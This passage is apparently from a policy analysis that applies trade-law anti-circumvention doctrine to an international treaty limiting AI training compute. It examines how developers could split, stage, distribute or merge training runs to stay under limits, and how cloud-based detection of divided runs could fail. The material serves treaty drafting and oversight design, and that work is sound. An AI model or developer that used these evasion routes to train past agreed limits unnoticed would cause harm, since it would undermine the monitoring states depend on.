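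This makes the numbers in an order less reliable for those who must follow them. The law firm GW Thompson Law warns importers that they may be liable retroactively after *Deacero*, and calls an earlier ruling, which let Commerce extend an order on wax candles to candles made of other materials, "abominable". The warning is fair, but a strict reading of the order would have let any exporter escape it by adjusting its rolling mill.

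### The European percentages

The European Union gives assemblers more certainty. Article 13 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/1036 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) first defines circumvention in general terms, as a change in the pattern of trade that results from a practice with "insufficient due cause or economic justification" apart from the duty. The definition also requires evidence that the practice causes injury or undermines the duty's effect, and that the goods are still dumped. This is partly a test of motive, like the principal purpose test in tax treaties, but a company can pass it with a good business reason.

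Article 13 adds specific conditions for treating assembly as circumvention. The operation must have started or grown substantially since the anti-dumping investigation opened, or just before. Parts from the country under the duty must make up at least 60% of the value of all the parts, and the value added during assembly must be no more than 25% of the manufacturing cost. The assembled goods must also undermine the duty's effect, and there must be evidence of dumping.

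Suppose the EU puts a duty on electric bicycles from Country X, and a manufacturer opens an assembly plant in Poland a month later. Each bicycle contains €400 of parts, and €300 of that, or 75%, comes from X, so the plant fails the 60% test. Assembly accounts for €80 of the €480 total manufacturing cost, or about 17%, which is too little to qualify for the exemption. If the other conditions hold, the EU can extend the duty to the parts.

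The manufacturer could avoid the duty in two ways. It could buy more parts elsewhere until only €230 worth, or 57.5%, came from X. Or it could do more work in Poland, so that this work made up €140 of a total cost of €540, or about 26%. The second option would work even if three quarters of the parts still came from X, because the EU treats a plant that does that much work as a real factory.

The European Union also exempts individual producers who show that they are not circumventing the duty. Foreign producers once also had to prove that they were unrelated to any company subject to the duty. An amendment removed that requirement, and the current text, *Article 13 Circumvention*, lets a subsidiary of such a company get an exemption if it shows that it is not itself circumventing the duty.

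### Solar cells from Southeast Asia

American law sets no fixed percentages, which mattered in a dispute over solar cells. Manufacturers make a cell from a silicon wafer by forming a p/n junction, the boundary between two differently treated layers that lets the cell generate electricity. Since 2012, the United States has charged duties on cells from China, and it treats a cell as coming from the country where the junction was formed. Chinese companies made wafers in China and formed the junctions in Southeast Asia, so their cells did not legally count as Chinese.

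In April 2022, at the request of the American manufacturer Auxin Solar, Commerce opened an inquiry into solar cells and panels from Cambodia, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam. These countries provided about 80% of American supply, and the market stopped, according to Morgan Lewis' *Invalidation of Solar Tariff Moratorium Stayed Pending Appeal* (2025). In June, President Biden declared an emergency and allowed duty-free imports from the four countries for two years.

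The U.S. Court of International Trade's *Canadian Solar International Limited v. United States* (2025) describes how Commerce went on to find circumvention in Thailand, although most of its own factors pointed the other way. Only research and development suggested that the Thai work was minor for the company Trina, while the value of the processing also suggested this for Canadian Solar. Commerce gave research decisive weight because it considered research the main driver of the solar industry, and the most demanding research went into the wafers, which came from China. Canadian Solar spent more than four times as much on research in China as in Thailand.

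The companies argued that Commerce had never before found circumvention when most of the factors were against it. The judge upheld the finding in May 2025 because the statute requires Commerce to weigh the factors, not count them. He found that Commerce had made one error, discounting the Thai investment partly because Chinese parent companies controlled it. Affiliation matters only after Commerce has decided that the work is minor. The error didn't change the result, because the research factor alone had settled it.

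Canadian Solar's Thai processing accounted for between 26% and 34% of the cells' import value, and Commerce called this small. The EU measures added value as a share of manufacturing cost, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a plant adding that much value might well have qualified for the EU's exemption.

Results for the other countries varied with the facts. The U.S. Court of International Trade notes that Commerce cleared a Malaysian producer, Jinko, whose local research was significant. The court upheld the finding against cells from Cambodia. It sent the Vietnamese finding back to Commerce, then accepted a revised version in March 2026. MLex's *Vietnamese company appeals US trade court ruling on solar cells* (2026) reports that Trina's Vietnamese company appealed in May.

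The pause in duties is also still in court. In 2025, the trade court ruled it unlawful and ordered Commerce to collect duties on imports whose customs bills were not yet final. Bloomberg Law's *US Trade Court Rules Biden-Era Solar Tariff Moratorium Invalid* (2025) cites an estimate of $54 billion to $67 billion. The federal government dropped its appeal in February 2026, but private companies continued theirs, and collection was still on hold in September, according to K&L Gates' *Retroactive Solar Duty Exposure Remains Unresolved as Federal Circuit Appeal Proceeds* (2026). Buyers have already installed many of the panels, and developers, contractors and suppliers may have to dispute who pays.

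Commerce can also avoid the question of circumvention by opening a new investigation. Law360's *US Finalizes Duties Rates For 3 Asian Countries' Solar Cells* reports that in September 2026 Commerce set final duties on solar cells from India, Laos and Indonesia after finding that they were dumped and subsidised. It therefore didn't need to link the cells to the Chinese orders.

### The 1990 ruling against Europe

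These are national and EU rules, and a state harmed by one may claim that it breaks a treaty. Japan made such a claim in 1988 under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), against the European Economic Community (EEC), the EU's predecessor. The EEC had duties on Japanese products such as typewriters and photocopiers, and Japanese companies were assembling them inside the EEC. A 1987 regulation allowed the EEC to charge a duty on the finished products if the assembler was related to a manufacturer subject to a duty, had started or expanded assembly after the duty investigation opened, and used Japanese parts for at least 60% of the total value of parts.

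GATT's panel report *EEC – Regulation on Imports of Parts and Components* (1990) ruled for Japan. It first held that the charges were internal taxes rather than customs duties, because the EEC imposed them on products leaving a factory inside its own territory. The taxes applied to products with Japanese parts but not to products with European ones, and GATT prohibits such discrimination.

The EEC argued that an exception for measures "necessary to secure compliance with" lawful regulations also covers measures against conduct that undermines a regulation's objectives. The panel held that the exception covers only the enforcement of obligations. The Japanese companies had no obligation to pay anti-dumping duties on products they made in Europe, so there was nothing to enforce. A broader reading would have let governments ignore the conditions that GATT attaches to each kind of trade restriction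 whenever those conditions hindered a regulation's objectives.

The ruling didn't settle whether states may act against circumvention in general. The United States had argued that GATT's article on anti-dumping allows it, and that substance should prevail over form. The panel declined to consider this because the EEC had not relied on that article. It also found that because the regulation permitted the duties without requiring them, the EEC could keep it. The EEC asked the panel to reconsider and was refused, according to the European Commission's *EEC Comments on the Panel Report* (1990). GATT's members adopted the report anyway, as the WTO's *Participation in GATT Disputes (1948-1995)* records. The EU now extends duties to imported parts instead of charging the finished product.

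Governments were already negotiating rules on circumvention when the panel reported. They could not agree on a text, so the anti-dumping agreement of the World Trade Organization, which replaced the GATT system in 1995, has no rule on the subject. Ministers referred the issue to a committee, and importing countries still apply their own tests. If a training treaty doesn't say when several runs count as one, each party could similarly judge the others' developers by its own standard.

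The panel's reasoning would also help a state accused of letting developers split their training. If a treaty allows its parties to take measures to enforce a ban, an accuser could not easily use that power against runs that comply with the ban but undermine its purpose. The accuser would first have to persuade the tribunal to interpret the ban itself more broadly.

### A student trained abroad

Suppose a company in State A owns a teacher model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP before the treaty. Its subsidiary in State B uses the teacher's outputs to train a student with 2 × 10^23 FLOP, well below the main limit in the MIRI draft. The outputs are like parts, and training the student is like assembling them in a third country.

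The American approach would favour extending the restriction to the student, because most of the research went into the teacher, just as most of the research for solar cells went into the wafers. The law firm Cassidy Levy Kent describes another case, in which the Federal Circuit let Commerce compare a company's re-rolling of steel in the United Arab Emirates with the entire production process in China, from the blast furnace onward. By the same method, the student's own training is less than 1% of the total.

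However, trade officials can look up what a part cost, but there is no equivalent figure for a teacher's outputs. If generating them took 5 × 10^22 FLOP and only that compute is counted, the student's own training is 80% of the total, which is hardly minor. The percentages were supposed to settle whether to count the teacher's training, but they are only useful once somebody has decided that. There is also no obvious share to assign to each student, because the same outputs can train any number of them, whereas a wafer ends up in a single cell.

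A more basic difficulty is that rules on third-country assembly apply only if there is already an order against the original goods. If the teacher model was lawful, as an older model would be under the MIRI draft, there is no finding against it to extend. The treaty would first have to restrict what people may do with that model.

The solar ruling on affiliation does carry over to AI training. If the same company owns both the teacher and student models, that may justify a closer look, but it isn't evidence of how much the student gained from the teacher.

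### Light further training

The rule on minor alterations would help against relabelling. If a treaty restricted a particular model, a developer shouldn't be able to escape the restriction by fine-tuning the model for an hour and renaming it. The model would have the same abilities and uses as before, and the change would have cost almost nothing, so nearly all of Commerce's factors would support treating the renamed model as the original.

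But trade law catches an altered product because the alteration is minor. A treaty on dangerous AI is mainly meant to cover further training that changes a model a lot, which is by definition not a minor alteration. The cost of the change, one of Commerce's five factors, is an especially poor guide because a small amount of post-training can noticeably improve a model. The trade rule can therefore keep an old restriction on a barely altered model, but it can't identify when further training creates a prohibited one.

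An accuser would misuse *Deacero* by citing it against a single run of 9.5 × 10^23 FLOP, even though that run is 5% below the MIRI draft's main limit, just as the rod was 5% thinner than the order's minimum. The minimum diameter helped to describe a product that was already injuring American steelmakers, and Commerce found that the thinner rod was essentially the same product. The figure of 10^24 FLOP is the limit the parties chose, not part of a description of something else, and a tribunal that extended it to 9.5 × 10^23 would have no reason to stop there. For runs below 10^22 FLOP, the draft's express right to train without oversight looks more like the exclusion in *Wheatland Tube*, which Commerce had to respect.

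### New methods

Suppose researchers find a method, after the treaty takes effect, that gives a model trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP the abilities that used to require 10^25. The rule on later-developed goods seems to fit this case well, because the new model does the same work for the same users, and some extra abilities wouldn't exempt it.

Applying the rule would turn a limit on computation into a limit on abilities, though, which the states that agreed to the original limit might never have accepted. Several of the American factors also depend on a market, but a developer may keep a dangerous model for its own use, with no customers, sales channels or advertisements to compare. The International Trade Commission's role would be easier to copy. A treaty could require a separate technical body to find, before a limit covered a new method, that the resulting models posed the danger the limit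 was meant to address.

In *Deacero*, Commerce would not treat the thin rod as later-developed because such rod had been on sale before the order. Similarly, a treaty clause on later-developed methods probably wouldn't cover distillation, staged training or the continued pretraining of old models, because developers already use them, so the drafters would have to name these methods.

### Extending a duty and finding a breach

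None of these trade rules treats the manufacturer as a wrongdoer. Deacero was free to make thin rod, and the solar companies were free to build factories in Thailand. The government extended the duty to their goods, and importers could pay it or buy something else. This helps explain why courts accept tests as loose as the one in the solar case. A tribunal should hesitate to use the same tests to find that a state has broken a treaty.

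A treaty could instead adopt the extension itself. A technical body might decide that all further training from a certain checkpoint will count towards one total, and only training after that decision could be a breach. The European Union applies an extended duty from slightly before the decision, starting on the date when customs officials began to register the suspect imports. Importers know from that date that they may have to pay. Inspectors could give developers the same kind of notice when they opened an inquiry.

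Investigations like these could take too long to enforce a limit on AI training. The EU allows nine months and American law about 300 days, and a developer could finish a large training run in either period. A government can collect an unpaid duty years later, and may still do so from the solar importers, but it can't undo the training of a model that someone has already copied. Notice of an investigation would therefore have to come with an order to pause the training until the inquiry ended, and a developer whose runs turned out to be unrelated would have lost those months for nothing.

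## When are several small runs one large run?

Whether two runs count as one depends mostly on what happens to the parameters. A developer can train one set of parameters in stages, train copies of a model in several places and keep them synchronized, or train different models separately and combine them at the end. Developers do all of this for ordinary engineering reasons, so a tribunal couldn't treat any of these patterns alone as a sign of evasion.

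### Stages on the same parameters

Large training runs are often interrupted. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 chips, and *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a count of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. If every restart counted as a new run, this training would count as more than 400 runs, even though Meta was not trying to split it up.

Developers also divide training on purpose. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, built an open model with 32 billion parameters. The team first trained it on 5.5 trillion tokens of general data (pre-training), then on 100 billion tokens chosen to improve skills such as mathematics and coding (mid-training), and then on another 100 billion tokens with many long documents, so that it could handle longer inputs. Each stage continued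 from the parameters of the previous one.

By the usual formula, the first of these stages took about 1.06 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than the MIRI draft's main limit of 10^24. It ran for 9.5 days on 512 chips and then for 35 days on 1,024. If adding chips ended one run and started another, this stage would count as two runs, both under the limit. Dividing the total in proportion to chip time gives about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP for the first and 9.3 × 10^23 for the second.

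The draft's wording makes that reading hard to defend. Under Article IV, the Coalition Technical Body can pause a training run until it is safe for the run "to proceed", and a run that a state has halted may "resume" with approval. A run that continues after an interruption must therefore still be the same run. The Technical Body also approves in advance some small changes that a developer may make during training, so such a change doesn't start a new run either.

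Whether planned stages count as one run is less clear. Suppose a developer trains a model in three stages of 4 × 10^23 FLOP, with the second and third each starting from the previous stage's checkpoint. If all three are pre-training, they make one run of 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, 20% above the main limit. The draft defines pre-training as "the training run by which an AI's parameters are initially optimized", which suggests that each model has only one pre-training run. Calling the second and third stages post-training, or only the third, doesn't help the developer, because each stage is four times the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP.

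The developer's best reply comes from the commentary by Scher and colleagues, which says the 10^23 limit was meant for models that existed before the agreement. This model is new, so the developer could call the later stages post-training and argue that only the main limit applies to each of them. But the definition of post-training covers new models too, and a tribunal would probably follow it, since a treaty's text counts for more than its drafters' explanations. Negotiators should still settle the point in Article IV, because the developer's argument has some basis.

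They would also need to decide where mid-training belongs. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) places it between pre-training and post-training. Under the MIRI draft, pre-training comes before any "task- or domain-specific adaptation". The Olmo 3 mid-training data mixed some of the best pre-training text with mathematics problems, code and examples of instructions, so lawyers could argue that mid-training is part of either pre-training or post-training. The three-stage example is a breach either way, but a smaller mid-training stage might be legal as the end of pre-training and illegal as post-training.

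### Parallel runs that exchange updates

Developers train every large model on many chips in parallel, because one chip would take far too long. In the most common method, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and works through different data. The groups then average their corrections to the model so that the copies stay the same. They normally do this after every step, which requires very fast connections, so the chips are usually in one place.

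Newer methods let each group train alone for many steps before it exchanges anything, so the groups can be far apart. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a model with 72 billion parameters that was trained over ordinary internet connections on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Participants could join and leave freely. The project aimed to let people without a giant data centre help build large models.

The training took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP by the usual formula. If fifty participants had split it equally, each would have contributed about 9.5 × 10^21 FLOP, just below the MIRI draft's reporting threshold. But they would all have been training one set of parameters, so the draft's definition of a training run fits the whole project much better than any participant's share.

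The draft's rules on chips support the same reading. Under Article II, chips in different places form one cluster if somebody has networked them "to perform workloads together". It would be odd to count fifty groups of chips as one cluster because they share a workload, but count that workload as fifty runs.

Such runs are therefore fairly easy to add together in law, but someone has to find them first. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* and Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) suggest that advances in distributed training are making it less safe to assume that a large run needs one large, visible data centre.

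### Models trained apart and combined

Some developers train models separately because their data can't be combined. *FlexOlmo* (2025) describes a system whose parts learn from different datasets at different times. Other developers want separate teams to work on different skills. *Command A* (2025) reports that the AI company Cohere trained six specialised versions of one model, for areas such as code, mathematics and safety, and then merged their parameters. *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026) notes that a growing number of post-training projects work this way.

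A developer can combine the results in several ways. If the versions started from the same model, the developer can often average their parameters. The Olmo 3 team did two mid-training runs in parallel and merged the resulting models. A developer can also join the models in a mixture of experts, with a small component called a router that chooses which of them to use. *Branch-Train-MiX* (2024) copied a model, trained the copies completely separately on different subjects, joined them as experts and trained the result further. *No Need to Talk* (2024) describes up to 32 independently trained experts of 1.3 billion parameters each, with routers as small as 4.4 million parameters. Finally, the developer can leave the models unchanged and average their outputs.

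Suppose a developer trains four models from scratch with 3 × 10^23 FLOP each and connects them with a router. The total is 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, the same as in the three-stage example. But each model has its own parameters and its own pre-training, so there appear to be four runs, each well below 10^24 FLOP. The post-training limit doesn't apply to pre-training, and a small router adds very little computation. Training the combined model further is post-training, but the draft allows up to 10^23 FLOP of that. The developer may therefore escape both limits.

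An accuser has one decent argument from the text, which is that all four runs optimised the parameters of a single AI. The draft defines an AI as a "computational system" that performs certain tasks, and four models behind a router are arguably one system. The developer would answer that no such AI existed during the training, which is a good answer if the idea of combining the models came only afterwards. But if the developer planned the combination from the start, a tribunal could reasonably see the four models as parts of one AI under construction.

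The European Commission's guidelines would add the four models together, while Erben and colleagues would count only one of them.

Some evidence suggests that separately trained models can together perform as well as a bigger one. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on only 200 million tokens, repeating the data many times. Extrapolating from their results, they estimated that making a single model ever larger would reduce its loss, a measure of prediction error, to 3.43 at best. They estimated that averaging the outputs of more and more models with 300 million parameters would reduce the loss to 3.34, and three such models were enough to get below 3.43.

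But the researchers chose a setting with little data and unlimited computation, and training each small model took only about 6 × 10^18 FLOP. The result is a reason not to dismiss combined models as harmless, though it doesn't show that four models of 3 × 10^23 FLOP would match one of 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

### Five possible links

A tribunal or a drafter could count several runs as one if they share parameters, follow a common plan, happen close together in time or are under common control, or if one depends on another. Each criterion covers some of the patterns but also includes runs that have nothing to do with evasion.

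| Link | Stages on the same parameters | Parallel runs that exchange updates | Models trained apart and combined | Innocent runs it may add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared parameters | Yes | Yes | Only after somebody combines them | Rival teams' work on the same open model |
| Common plan | If planned from the start | Yes | If planned from the start | Failed runs and scaling experiments |
| Dependence | Yes, in one direction | Yes | Usually not | Experiments that taught the developer something |
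| Closeness in time | Only without long gaps | Yes | Only if trained at about the same time | Unrelated jobs in the same weeks |
| Common control | If one developer does all the stages | If one developer runs all the sites | If one developer trains all the models | Everything a large company trains |

Shared parameters are the most dependable link between training stages, but the tribunal should count only the stages in one finished model's line of descent. Suppose twelve rival companies download the same open model and each trains it further with 9 × 10^22 FLOP. Every company's model shares parameters with the original and, through it, with the other eleven. If all of this counted as one run, the companies would have jointly used 1.08 × 10^24 FLOP and broken the main limit without communicating. A rival's training belongs in a model's total only if somebody merges the two models.

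Following the line of descent also leaves out failed runs. When training goes wrong, the developer returns to an earlier checkpoint, and the training done since then contributes nothing to the final parameters. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) recommends counting that compute anyway, on the grounds that developers could otherwise hide large parts of a project. This may suit a reporting rule better than a ban. Under a ban, a developer that failed twice at 4 × 10^23 FLOP and succeeded on a third attempt of the same size would be counted at 1.2 × 10^24, although only a third of that compute went into the final model. The case for counting discarded work is stronger when a developer trains many versions and keeps the best, because the selection improves the result.

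Tax courts applying the end-result test look for a common plan, and such a plan could connect the four models trained apart. But it is hard to decide how much a plan covers. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final training runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on computation for research and development in 2024. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the figures were 22.6% and 12.3% over roughly a year. The rest went on things like experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released.

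Suppose the final run also accounted for a tenth of a project's FLOP. If that run used 2 × 10^23 FLOP, the rest of the project would add 1.8 × 10^24, bringing the total to twice the limit. The real effect is probably smaller, because Denain and Wu measured spending, and experiments tend to get fewer operations out of each chip. But even a much smaller effect would penalize developers who test their methods carefully.

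Developers train small models to learn which data and settings are likely to work in a large one. The Olmo 3 team ran such experiments with up to 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, or about 6 × 10^20 FLOP each, but the small models' parameters did not go into the 32-billion-parameter model. To exclude such experiments, the test should be whether the developer planned to put several runs into one model, which is narrower than whether it planned to use them to develop one. Some trials would still count under the MIRI draft, which includes large hyperparameter searches. The Olmo 3 team fine-tuned its model with four different learning rates in parallel, and if that search was large enough, the trials with the rejected learning rates would count too.

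Plans can also change. After releasing its first 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, the same team continued its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days and released an improved version. If a developer decides to continue only after seeing the results, a test based on the original plan misses the extension, but the shared parameters still connect it to the earlier training.

The mutual-interdependence test from tax law is too strict. Pre-training is worthwhile even if the developer never trains the model again, so the first stage would usually count as a separate transaction. The participants in the Covenant project weren't mutually dependent either, since any of them could leave without stopping the others. A tribunal could ask instead whether the later run needed something from the earlier one, but that would be too broad, because a large run also needs the lessons of small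 experiments. If the tribunal excluded lessons and counted only parameters and updates, it would be applying the first link again. Dependence is still useful for experts that a developer trained separately, because a model that handles only code, and does everything else badly, makes more sense as part of a larger system than as a product.

The time between runs is a poor test of whether they count as one, because a developer can wait between them, as in the discussion of nuclear tests. It can support a presumption that a job restarted within hours is the same run. Otherwise, closeness in time is mostly evidence that a data centre was busy.

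A test of common control groups too many runs together in large companies and too few in open projects. One company may train a speech recogniser, a weather model and a chatbot in the same year, and their combined total doesn't indicate how dangerous any of them is. In a project like Covenant, many participants train the same parameters but have no common owner, so the test misses them. Casper and colleagues treat several legal entities in a formal partnership as one developer, which would stop a company from dividing one model among partners and counting each share separately. They acknowledge that crowdsourced projects would need more detailed rules.

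The best starting point is therefore to add up all the training that went into one model's parameters. To count separately trained models as one run, the tribunal would also need evidence of a plan to combine them. Without that requirement, somebody who merged two open models of 6 × 10^23 FLOP each could create a prohibited model with almost no computation, and the original developers might be in breach because of what a stranger did. The drawback is that an unplanned combination would stay legal however capable it was.

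### Looking for runs that belong together

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes a way for cloud companies, which rent out chips, to detect training that has been divided into smaller runs. It compares dividing a run with structuring in finance, the offence in the Ratzlaf case. The comparison is helpful for detection, because in both cases somebody has to add up records that look harmless individually. It is less helpful for deciding whether the limit was breached, because ten payments of $9,500 always total $95,000, but ten models of 10^23 FLOP don't make a model of 10^24 unless somebody combines them, and perhaps not even then.

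The design assumes that fewer than ten cloud companies can host the largest training runs. These companies would check their customers' identities, record the computation and data traffic of each job, and report large jobs to each other or to a central body.

A program first sorts the jobs by total operations, operations per second and the speed of the connections between machines. It labels a job as training if the customer declares it or if all three measures are high, and as potential training if only one or two are. Seferis and Fist suggest setting the cutoff for high total operations at 10^24 when the legal threshold is 10^26, so that the program also detects smaller pieces of a large run.

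A second program examines one customer's suspected jobs within a period of time. It adds up jobs that run one after another, without checking whether they share a checkpoint. It adds up parallel jobs only if they exchange more than a set amount of data. It then considers both kinds together. If the sum reaches the legal threshold, or if the jobs run faster than a set rate, the program marks the customer "to-be-inspected". Otherwise it marks the customer "benign".

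With a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, this rule would flag the model trained in three stages and also a customer who trained three unrelated models of the same size one after another. It would not add together the compute used for four models trained at the same time if they exchanged no data, although each might still be referred to an inspector under the speed rule.

The speed rule is very broad at a threshold as low as 10^24 FLOP. Seferis and Fist would set the rate so that a prohibited model would take at least three or four years to train. At this threshold, that rate is roughly the full speed of eight to eleven H100 chips, so almost any training job in a monitored data centre would qualify. The rule fits much better with the 10^26 FLOP threshold they had in mind. They accept false alarms in any case, because they consider an unnecessary inspection much less harmful than a missed training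 run.

They concede that the method fails if developers can train parts of a model almost independently and combine them later. Branch-Train-MiX claims this is possible, but they note that its experiments were far smaller than the training of the most advanced models. They add that the problem would be worse if the independent parts could also be small. For parallel runs that do exchange updates, they argue that even a thousandfold cut in communication would leave large, regular transfers that a cloud company could recognise.

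This argument rests on assumptions about what cloud companies can record. Seferis and Fist report no experiment, and they note that the public datasets of cloud jobs don't represent frontier model training, so nobody knows how often the program would miss a divided run or wrongly flag a legitimate one. Inspectors under the MIRI draft would have better information because they could read the code and ask for checkpoints. An accusing state could use a flag from such a program to justify asking for the code and checkpoints, but it would need those records to prove a breach.

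## When does further training of an existing model become a prohibited run?

Training that a developer planned in stages is fairly easy to count as one run. It is harder to decide how to treat a developer who further trains a finished model, perhaps one that someone else lawfully trained years earlier. Almost every model in use has had some further training, and most of it is harmless, so a treaty needs a cut-off below which further training is allowed.

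### From fine-tuning to continued pretraining

Most further training is light fine-tuning, such as teaching a model to write in a company's style. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) estimate that this usually takes under 1% of the compute used in pre-training, and sometimes under 0.01%. Inspectors couldn't examine every modified model. The paper notes that in late 2024 the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone.

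Large-scale reinforcement learning can take as much computation as pretraining did. Continued pretraining can too, since it resumes general training on large amounts of data. A developer can also enlarge a trained model by adding untrained parameters and then training the result. The enlarged model learns faster than a new one of the same size because part of it is already trained.

Pistillo and Villalobos point out that pre-training and fine-tuning use the same basic operations and differ only in the amount of training, the type of data and the effect. A developer could therefore describe a large amount of continued pre-training as fine-tuning. Most proposed cut-offs are amounts of computation because the amount of training is the easiest of the three differences to check.

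### How much computation now comes after pre-training

From GPT-1 to GPT-4, OpenAI increased pre-training about a millionfold. Leading developers then began giving pre-trained models large amounts of reinforcement learning instead, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that post-training alone drove 18 months of improvement. A treaty that counted only pre-training would not have covered the training that produced those gains.

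Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* attributes the drop partly to OpenAI's decision to focus on post-training, which gave better returns. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more computation than GPT-4.5 if experiments are included, so which project was bigger depends on what is counted.

The clearest figure from 2026 is for Composer 1.5, a model from the coding company Cursor. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that Cursor used more computation for reinforcement learning than for pre-training the base model. Cursor had scaled up the reinforcement learning twentyfold on the same base. If the two stages of Composer 1.5 used about equal computation, the reinforcement learning before that increase used about 5% as much as pre-training. A single update can therefore raise a model's further training from a small fraction of its pre-training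 computation to more than all of it.

These examples don't give a share for the whole industry. Erben and colleagues noted in 2025 that DeepSeek was the only developer of reasoning models to have published details of how it trained them or divided up the computation. The balance may also shift back toward pre-training, since SemiAnalysis believes OpenAI has fixed its problems there.

### Where the 15% figure comes from

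Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting fine-tuning towards a threshold once it exceeds 15% of the model's original training computation. They want to separate ordinary fine-tuning from "disguised model retraining", and they look for the smallest amount of training that reliably improves a model.

They start from a 2022 study of how models improve with scale, known as the Chinchilla paper. On their reading, a model's loss (its prediction error) is proportional to its training computation raised to the power −0.15, so doubling the computation lowers the loss by about 10%. They estimate that random variation in the loss has a standard deviation of about 1%. To be 95% sure that an improvement is real, they therefore require a fall of about two standard deviations, or 2%. If x is the extra computation as a fraction of the original:

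(1 + x)^(−0.15) = 0.98

1 + x = 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

The answer is 14.4%, which they round up to 15% to avoid false positives.

The cut-off depends heavily on both the exponent and the random variation. With an exponent of −0.10 it would be about 22%, and with −0.20 about 11%. If researchers could halve the random variation, a fall of 1% would be detectable and the cut-off would drop to 7%, although the models would be no more dangerous than before. The cut-off is the point where a change becomes detectable, which may be well above or below the point where it becomes a concern.

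The formula also describes models trained from scratch, where a developer can use extra computation for a larger model as well as more data. Further training normally leaves the model's size fixed, so 15% more computation probably improves general prediction by less than 2%. It may improve specific skills much more. Pistillo and Villalobos describe three families of models whose test scores changed markedly after fine-tuning with less than 10% of the original computation, and they cite a method that made large gains with 0.1% to 1%. The 15% rule is a reasonable way to ignore trivial changes, but assuming that every change below it is trivial would be risky.

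The rule adds successive rounds of further training together, which limits how far a developer can exploit it. Under a ban at 10^24 FLOP, a model just below the limit could receive almost 15% more training before any of it counted, bringing the model to about 1.15 × 10^24 FLOP. Any training beyond that would make all of the added training count toward the total.

Pistillo and Villalobos designed the rule for the 10^26-operation threshold in President Biden's executive order. At that scale, 15% would cost over $15 million, so the rule would not affect universities and small companies. At the MIRI draft's main limit, where a whole run costs about a million dollars, 15% would cost around $150,000, so many more organisations could afford to exceed that share.

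### One third, or a fixed amount

The EU uses a higher percentage for a different purpose. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model normally becomes the legal provider of the modified version if the modification takes more than a third as much computation as the original training. The Commission expects a modification that large to significantly change the model's abilities or risks, but it gives no calculation for the figure. It concedes that few modifications are yet that large.

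If the modifier doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original model and can't estimate it, the guidelines substitute a third of a legal threshold. This comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it doesn't.

The preliminary guidelines would also have counted a developer's own model as new if the developer modified it using more than about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. The final version applies this test only when another company modifies the model, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025).

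The one-third rule can leave nobody responsible for a model. Suppose Company A trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and Company B adds 2 × 10^24. The total of 1.1 × 10^25 is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. B used only 22% as much compute as A, so it normally doesn't become the provider, and A didn't do the training that took the model over the threshold. Apparently neither company would have the extra duties. A treaty that adopted the rule would have the same gap in its ban.

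California's vetoed SB 1047 set a fixed compute threshold for fine-tuning. The bill would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. Fine-tuning one of these with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have created another covered model. Pistillo and Villalobos read the bill as not applying to fine-tuning if the starting model took fewer than 10^26 operations. On that reading, a developer could have trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and fine-tuned it with another 9 × 10^25, and the resulting model would not have been covered.

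The MIRI draft also sets a fixed limit of 10^23 FLOP for a post-training run. This table shows how many FLOP of further training each rule would allow before it applied.

| Original training | 15% rule | EU one-third rule | SB 1047 | MIRI draft, per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^23 | 3 × 10^22 | 6.7 × 10^22 | No fine-tuning limit | 10^23 |
| 9 × 10^23 | 1.35 × 10^23 | 3 × 10^23 | No fine-tuning limit | 10^23 |
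| 4 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^24 | No fine-tuning limit | 10^23 |
| 2 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 | 6.7 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | 10^23 |

SB 1047 would not have limited fine-tuning of the three smaller models. Among the other three rules, the MIRI draft's has the highest limit for the smallest model, at 50% of the original training computation, but its limit for the largest model is by far the lowest of all four, at 0.05%. The European Commission prefers a percentage because training a larger model on the same amount of data takes more computation. By the usual formula, 10^23 FLOP is enough to train a 10-billion-parameter model on about 1.7 trillion tokens, but a 400-billion-parameter model on only about 42 billion.

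A proportional limit treats models of different sizes equally, which makes sense for a law about documentation. A fixed limit is better for a ban, because a proportional one would allow the most further training for the models that are already the most capable. The figure of 10^23 is still a guess.

### The moving baseline

A percentage also needs a baseline. The Commission's guidelines refer to "the original model", but they don't specify which version that is when several companies modify a model in turn.

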